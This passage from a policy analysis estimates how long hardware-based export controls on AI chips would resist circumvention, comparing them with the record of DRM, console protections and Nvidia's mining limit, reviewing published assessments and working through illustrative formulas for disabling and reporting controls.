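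| Nvidia mining limit, version 2, 2021 | Driver, firmware and chip | Under 3 months, partial | Over 11 months | Mining-software companies | Mining income | Version 3, on two new cards | Nvidia dropped it when mining ended |

### What goes with long and short survival

Restrictions have lasted longest when the check begins in the processor. The Xbox One's lasted longest of all, but the median for the four consoles released since 2013 is two years. Nvidia's mining limit, which depended on its driver and firmware as well as the chip, never stayed fully effective for as long as four months.

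Requiring attackers to repeat work on each device does little to delay the first break, but it can prevent widespread circumvention. Xbox One owners still have to solder parts to the console to bypass its protections, and anyone who wanted to use the leaked HDCP key needed custom hardware.

Requiring a product to connect online helps against customers who still want something from the seller. Blu-ray owners accepted new blacklists because they wanted new films, and Denuvo's 14-day online check stopped a bypass that had worked on most other games that used Denuvo.

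Weak motivation among attackers may matter as much as any of these factors. The GameCube's rather weak protection lasted a year while attackers were focused on the Xbox. Most Denuvo games stayed uncracked between 2020 and 2025, when apparently only two people were trying to crack them.

However, the worst weakness has been a secret that every device shares or that one source generates, because the seller can't replace it. Neither CSS nor HDCP recovered after its secret was exposed. Sellers and their licensees have also released material they should have kept private, which is how the first mining limit fell in 18 days. Attackers who earn money from partial progress don't wait until they can defeat a restriction completely. Mining-software companies defeated version 2 of the limit in steps and earned money from each one.

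The cases conflict in several places:

- The Switch's check sat in silicon and still fell in 13 months. Silicon lengthens survival only if the design is right when it leaves the factory.
- Denuvo's check sits in the weakest layer, yet its median game lasted longer than the first mining limit. The number of people trying seems to have outweighed the layer.
- The PlayStation 3 may have lasted because it ran Linux or because it was hard to break, since pirates failed for almost four years too.
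- The Xbox One lasted nearly six times as long as the PlayStation 4, and nobody can say how much its design, its weaker sales and its openness to homebrew each contributed.

### Estimates by layer and attacker

The ranges below run from the day restricted chips go on sale to the first defeat the attacker could use. "Observed" means the range is based on attackers of that kind defeating a consumer product whose check was in that layer, or on the closest case in the record. "Inferred" means the range is extrapolated from other attackers or layers. None of the ranges comes from an AI chip.

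| Where the check sits | Hobbyists and researchers | Resellers and companies selling unlocks | Large companies and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | Days to 5 months. Observed in games (Resident Evil 7, Denuvo's median) | Days to weeks. Observed on discs (SlySoft against AACS) | Days to weeks. Inferred from SlySoft |
| Driver and firmware | Up to a year. Observed, using other people's programs (mining limit) | Under 4 months for a partial defeat, about a year for a full one. Observed (mining limit) | Under a year. Inferred from the mining companies |
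| Firmware anchored in silicon | 1 to 12 years, most often about 2. Observed (Switch, PlayStation 4 and 5, Xbox One) | 1 to 4 years. Observed once at the top (PlayStation 3), otherwise inferred from hobbyists | Months to 6 years for one chip. Inferred (Xbox One's laboratory group). No case for thousands of chips |
| Dependence on a server | At least weeks. Observed (Denuvo's 14-day check) | No case | No case. Inferred to match the layer on the chip that obeys the server |

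No case in the record involves a restriction enforced only by a driver. The closest comparisons are programs that run entirely on the owner's computer, such as games protected by Denuvo and software players for Blu-ray discs. A signed driver is somewhat harder to alter than a game, but nobody had to alter the March 2021 driver to get around the restriction.

The third row leaves out the iPhone, which was broken in 11 days, and the other quick breaks on Steil's list from before 2010. Console makers have learned a good deal since then, and an AI chip designed in 2026 would start from what they learned. If chipmakers are unlikely to take as much trouble as Microsoft did, the bottom of the range should be lower.

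The server row has little in it because an AI chip does its work on the owner's premises, so a control lasts only as long as the component there that carries out the server's instructions. Using a server does make a broken control faster to repair. Sellers avoid the problem if they keep the whole product and only rent it out, as cloud companies do with AI chips, but the restriction then consists of deciding who may be a customer.

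Petrie's design for offline licensing by firmware update falls somewhere between the mining limit and the consoles in durability. Nvidia's H100 accepts only signed firmware, as the consoles do. But CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warned that chipmakers don't usually design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A fair estimate is therefore that the licensing would hold against a well-funded reseller for between about three months and about two years. Mining companies first weakened version 2 of the mining limit after about three months, and hobbyists broke the PlayStation 4 and 5 after about two years. This estimate is inferred from three products, none of which is an AI chip.

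For a licensing control built into new chips, the estimated range is one to six years against the same attacker. The low end comes from the Switch and the high end from the Xbox One's laboratory group.

The lower half of each range is the better guess for 2026. Almost all the console and mining dates come from before AI tools made software flaws much easier to find, and any defeats kept private would make the true survival times shorter than the public ones. Chipmakers can use the same tools on their firmware before release, which would make controls last longer, but no case yet shows how large either effect is.

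The biggest gap is in the last column. In no public case has anyone defeated a restriction on thousands of machines that then had to work together for weeks. Mining farms come closest, but each of their cards worked independently.

### Published judgements

None of the published assessments gives a survival time in years. Several include claims about which attackers a control would stop, and those claims can be checked against the DRM record.

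Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The first is commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and Ansari thinks current techniques could in principle deal with them. The second is well-resourced non-state groups that operate where the law isn't enforced against them. They could realistically mount physical attacks, but only on selected chips. The third is states, which can get into an individual chip with specialised laboratories, though Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari sees a more serious threat from states in interference during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

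The record supports the first of these judgements less well than the others. Nvidia's mining limit used signed drivers and signed firmware, the techniques Ansari has in mind, and mining-software companies still restored full speed within a year, so the judgement depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle". The history of the Xbox One fits the judgement on states better, since a laboratory group apparently got past its security and no wave of unlocked consoles followed.

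RAND's 2024 report on these mechanisms, as Ansari quotes it, found that the security features on current chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". It called for more research into whether such mechanisms could stay secure in an adversary's possession. A later RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), looked at controls on dangerous AI capabilities more broadly. It concluded that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently, and that controls can weaken even when policy stays the same. Tools that make a capability more expensive to acquire work on actors who are close to deciding that it isn't worth the price. A small reseller or a curious laboratory might be in that position, but a government that has already decided to train a large model is not.

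CNAS was more hopeful, though conditionally. It thought leading firms could harden the existing technology in as little as 18 months or as much as four years. Its design includes a security module on each chip that would block the chip from running on outdated firmware, so owners would have to install security fixes. In March 2021, Nvidia had nothing like this for the cards it had already sold. The module would work like AACS's blacklists, but owners would have a much stronger reason to update, because otherwise they would lose the use of the chip itself rather than access to new films. CNAS also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, which would produce direct evidence that no one has yet.

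The designers have become more cautious about firmware. Petrie wrote in 2024 that physical attacks could be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. The follow-up design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), acknowledges that firmware-based mechanisms could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure. It proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each new chip, each of which would check for permission separately. At the published size of about 40,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that this transistor budget is too small once engineers add the protections that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary.

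Designs that enclose the chip have the least evidence behind them, and none of it comes from consumer cases. Ansari quotes the designers of one, FlexHEG, as accepting that "early versions may need to compromise on security". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can hardware save us from software*, reports that in November 2024 FlexHEG projects received about $4 million and demonstrated an early prototype, but that the devices were not ready for deployment.

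Proponents want a firmware control first and a hardened chip later, but on the estimates above, the firmware control could fail before the chip is ready. If the firmware control lasts two years, the top of its range, the chip arrives in time only if chipmakers finish near the short end of CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years. If it lasts three months, the gap is more than a year even if chipmakers take only 18 months. Ansari cites a further four years before hardened chips would be widespread enough. A regulator who starts with firmware should expect to replace it at least once while waiting.

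### The dispute over the analogy

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, was early to compare hardware-enabled governance to DRM, calling the two "conceptually very similar". People who accept the comparison draw opposite conclusions from it.

Rohlf thinks consumer products make chip controls look more secure than they would be. CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate part of the processor that protects sensitive data, as a protection with a good record, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up in recent years. But defeating an export control would matter far more than unlocking a phone, so Rohlf expects attackers to invest significantly more and to find whatever flaw exists. Rohlf therefore argues that the implementation "must be near perfect to provide long term value". Flaws would also be harder to fix than in ordinary software, because the chip would be in the hands of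 the people it was meant to restrict.

Smugglers' markups on AI chips are many times what Microsoft aimed to make an Xbox hack cost, which supports the point about motive. O'Gara and colleagues add that covert evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages, which copying a film does not offer.

The opposite argument is that the consumer record makes chip controls look weaker than they would be. Consumer restrictions failed because once one owner broke them, everyone else could use the same method. AI chips have few large buyers, who need thousands of chips to work reliably, often depend on the manufacturer for support, and could not share a crack openly without alerting the chipmaker and prosecutors. Without open sharing, the darknet that Biddle and colleagues described could not form, and each group would have to pay to find its own crack.

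Both sides accept that much depends on the cost of bypassing the controls on each additional chip. Rohlf's worst case is a single flaw that applies to every chip, and the best Rohlf hopes for is a cost that grows in proportion to the number of chips. Ansari thinks the defender's advantage against states comes from that same proportional cost.

Nvidia's B200 chips sell for roughly $52,000 each in China. A $20 million research effort to circumvent the controls, spread over 10,000 chips, would add $2,000 to the cost of each, or about 4%. If each chip also needed $5,000 of bench work, the extra cost would be $7,000, or 13%. A buyer who already pays a smuggler's markup would probably pay that too. Labour isn't an obvious barrier either, because 40 technicians could get through 10,000 chips in a year if each chip took one working day.

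So the argument from scale is strong only if the work on each chip needs rare equipment, often ruins the chip, or leaves it unreliable. Ansari's judgement about laboratory attacks assumes something like this. Circumventing the Xbox One's restrictions needed only soldering, but it didn't become widespread because owners had little to gain, a reason that doesn't apply to a $52,000 chip.

The vendor-support argument holds only for buyers who could still lose their supply. The secrecy argument seems the best of the three because it applies to every kind of attacker. A company that openly sold unlocked AI chips would reveal itself to Nvidia and the Commerce Department as well as to customers.

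Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are making claims about different things. Rich and determined opponents shorten the time until a control is first defeated, while small numbers, reliability and secrecy limit how many chips the defeat spreads to. A control on AI chips could easily be defeated sooner than a games console's, with the defeat spreading to fewer devices.

### A worked example

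The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers is a measurement. Suppose a regulator refuses licences to a group of buyers who have nevertheless obtained chips. Each chip is useful for *L* years, the disabling control holds for *T* years, and after that the owners of a share *p* of the chips defeat it. The share of the chips' use that the control withholds is

1 − *p*(1 − *T*/*L*).

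Suppose the chips are useful for five years and the control holds for one. If every buyer then defeats it, the control has withheld 20% of the chips' use. If only a tenth of buyers can defeat it, they lose one year of use and the rest lose all five, so the control has withheld 92%.

| Control holds for | Every buyer defeats it | Half do | A tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 1% | 50% | 90% |
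| 1 year | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 2 years | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| 4 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |

If everyone eventually circumvents the control, only its survival time matters, and lasting two years instead of one doubles what it achieves. But if only a tenth circumvent it, the extra year adds just two percentage points. Designers who can choose should therefore usually make the first defeat hard to repeat rather than delay it.

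The example overstates the control's effect in some respects. It assumes that every buyer got the chips on the day the control came out. If sales ran evenly over two years and the control was defeated after one, buyers in the second year would lose nothing, and the average chip would lose only three months. The 20% would fall to 5%, while the 92% would fall only slightly, to just over 90%.

It also understates the control's effect because it counts each year of use equally. Newer chips overtake older ones, so early use is worth more. If each year's use were worth 30% less than the previous year's, the first year would account for 36% of the five-year value, and a control that everyone defeated after a year would still have withheld that share.

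The share *p* also has to be a share of chips, not of buyers. If the tenth of buyers who succeed own 60% of the chips, the control withholds 52% instead of 92%. If they include the one organisation the rule was aimed at, the average doesn't matter, because that organisation lost only one year in five.

The formula covers only chips that have the control. Rohlf objected that a control gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will get computing power in the easiest way available. If an organisation has 10,000 equally fast chips, 4,000 of them with the control, and defeats the control after a year, it has lost 20% of the use of those 4,000, or 8% of its total. The smuggled chips already in China would not have the control unless their owners chose to install an update that restricts them.

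Buyers may also switch to chips without a control. Consumers who disliked Spore's activation limit could not buy the game from another publisher, but a country that dislikes American controls may find another chip supplier. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit if buyers come to see their products as less politically encumbered than American ones. Few alternatives match Nvidia's best chips for now, so this is a reason to expect the share of chips a control covers to shrink gradually over the years, even if nobody breaks it.

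### Judging a reporting control

A reporting control does not restrict a chip's use even when it works perfectly, so the formula would score it zero. Its value depends on how people use the information it provides, and the time it takes to notice a missing chip is a better indicator of that value than how long the control survives.

A reporting control can fail in two ways, with very different consequences. If a chip stops reporting, the seller can tell that something is wrong. A chip due to report every week would be overdue within a week of disappearing, so the control is useful even if it can be broken this way, though the seller wouldn't know where the chip was. If a chip sends false reports, the seller learns nothing and may be more confident than before. Only false reporting resembles the defeat of a disabling control, and a survival time makes sense only for this kind of failure.

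Location verification by signal delay is open to the second kind because it relies on a secret key inside each chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that people with physical access could get hold of these keys. They propose identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities instead, and in small-scale tests their method picked out the right chip up to 100% of the time. The tests don't show how well it would work across hundreds of thousands of chips or against someone trying to fool it. The consumer cases don't help here, since sellers of discs, games and consoles had little reason to care where their products were.

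The closest evidence is the Super Micro case, in which replica servers allegedly fooled the human inspectors who made the reports. The machines were gone by the time prosecutors brought charges, about 29 months after the scheme allegedly began.

Detection of this kind can't bring chips back, but it can prevent further shipments. In another purely illustrative example, a buyer who diverts 1,000 chips a month and is noticed after 29 months gets 29,000 chips. A control that cut the delay to three months would limit the loss to 3,000, even if the buyer then defeated the control completely. This benefit depends on the seller or regulator cutting off supply, and on the buyer having no other source.

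Inspections can back up the electronic reports. If inspectors visited a random quarter of sites each year and always recognised a problem when they saw one, a false report would have a 42% chance of going undetected for three years. The replica servers are a reason to doubt that they would always recognise one. But visits are easy to repeat, and an operator with something to hide would risk being caught at each one.

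Controls that disable chips can borrow some of this. Ansari argues that controls used against states should meet the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering leaves evidence that someone can find later. A control built this way might stop blocking prohibited use after a year or two but still reveal tampering, provided that inspectors could still get into the building where the chips are kept.
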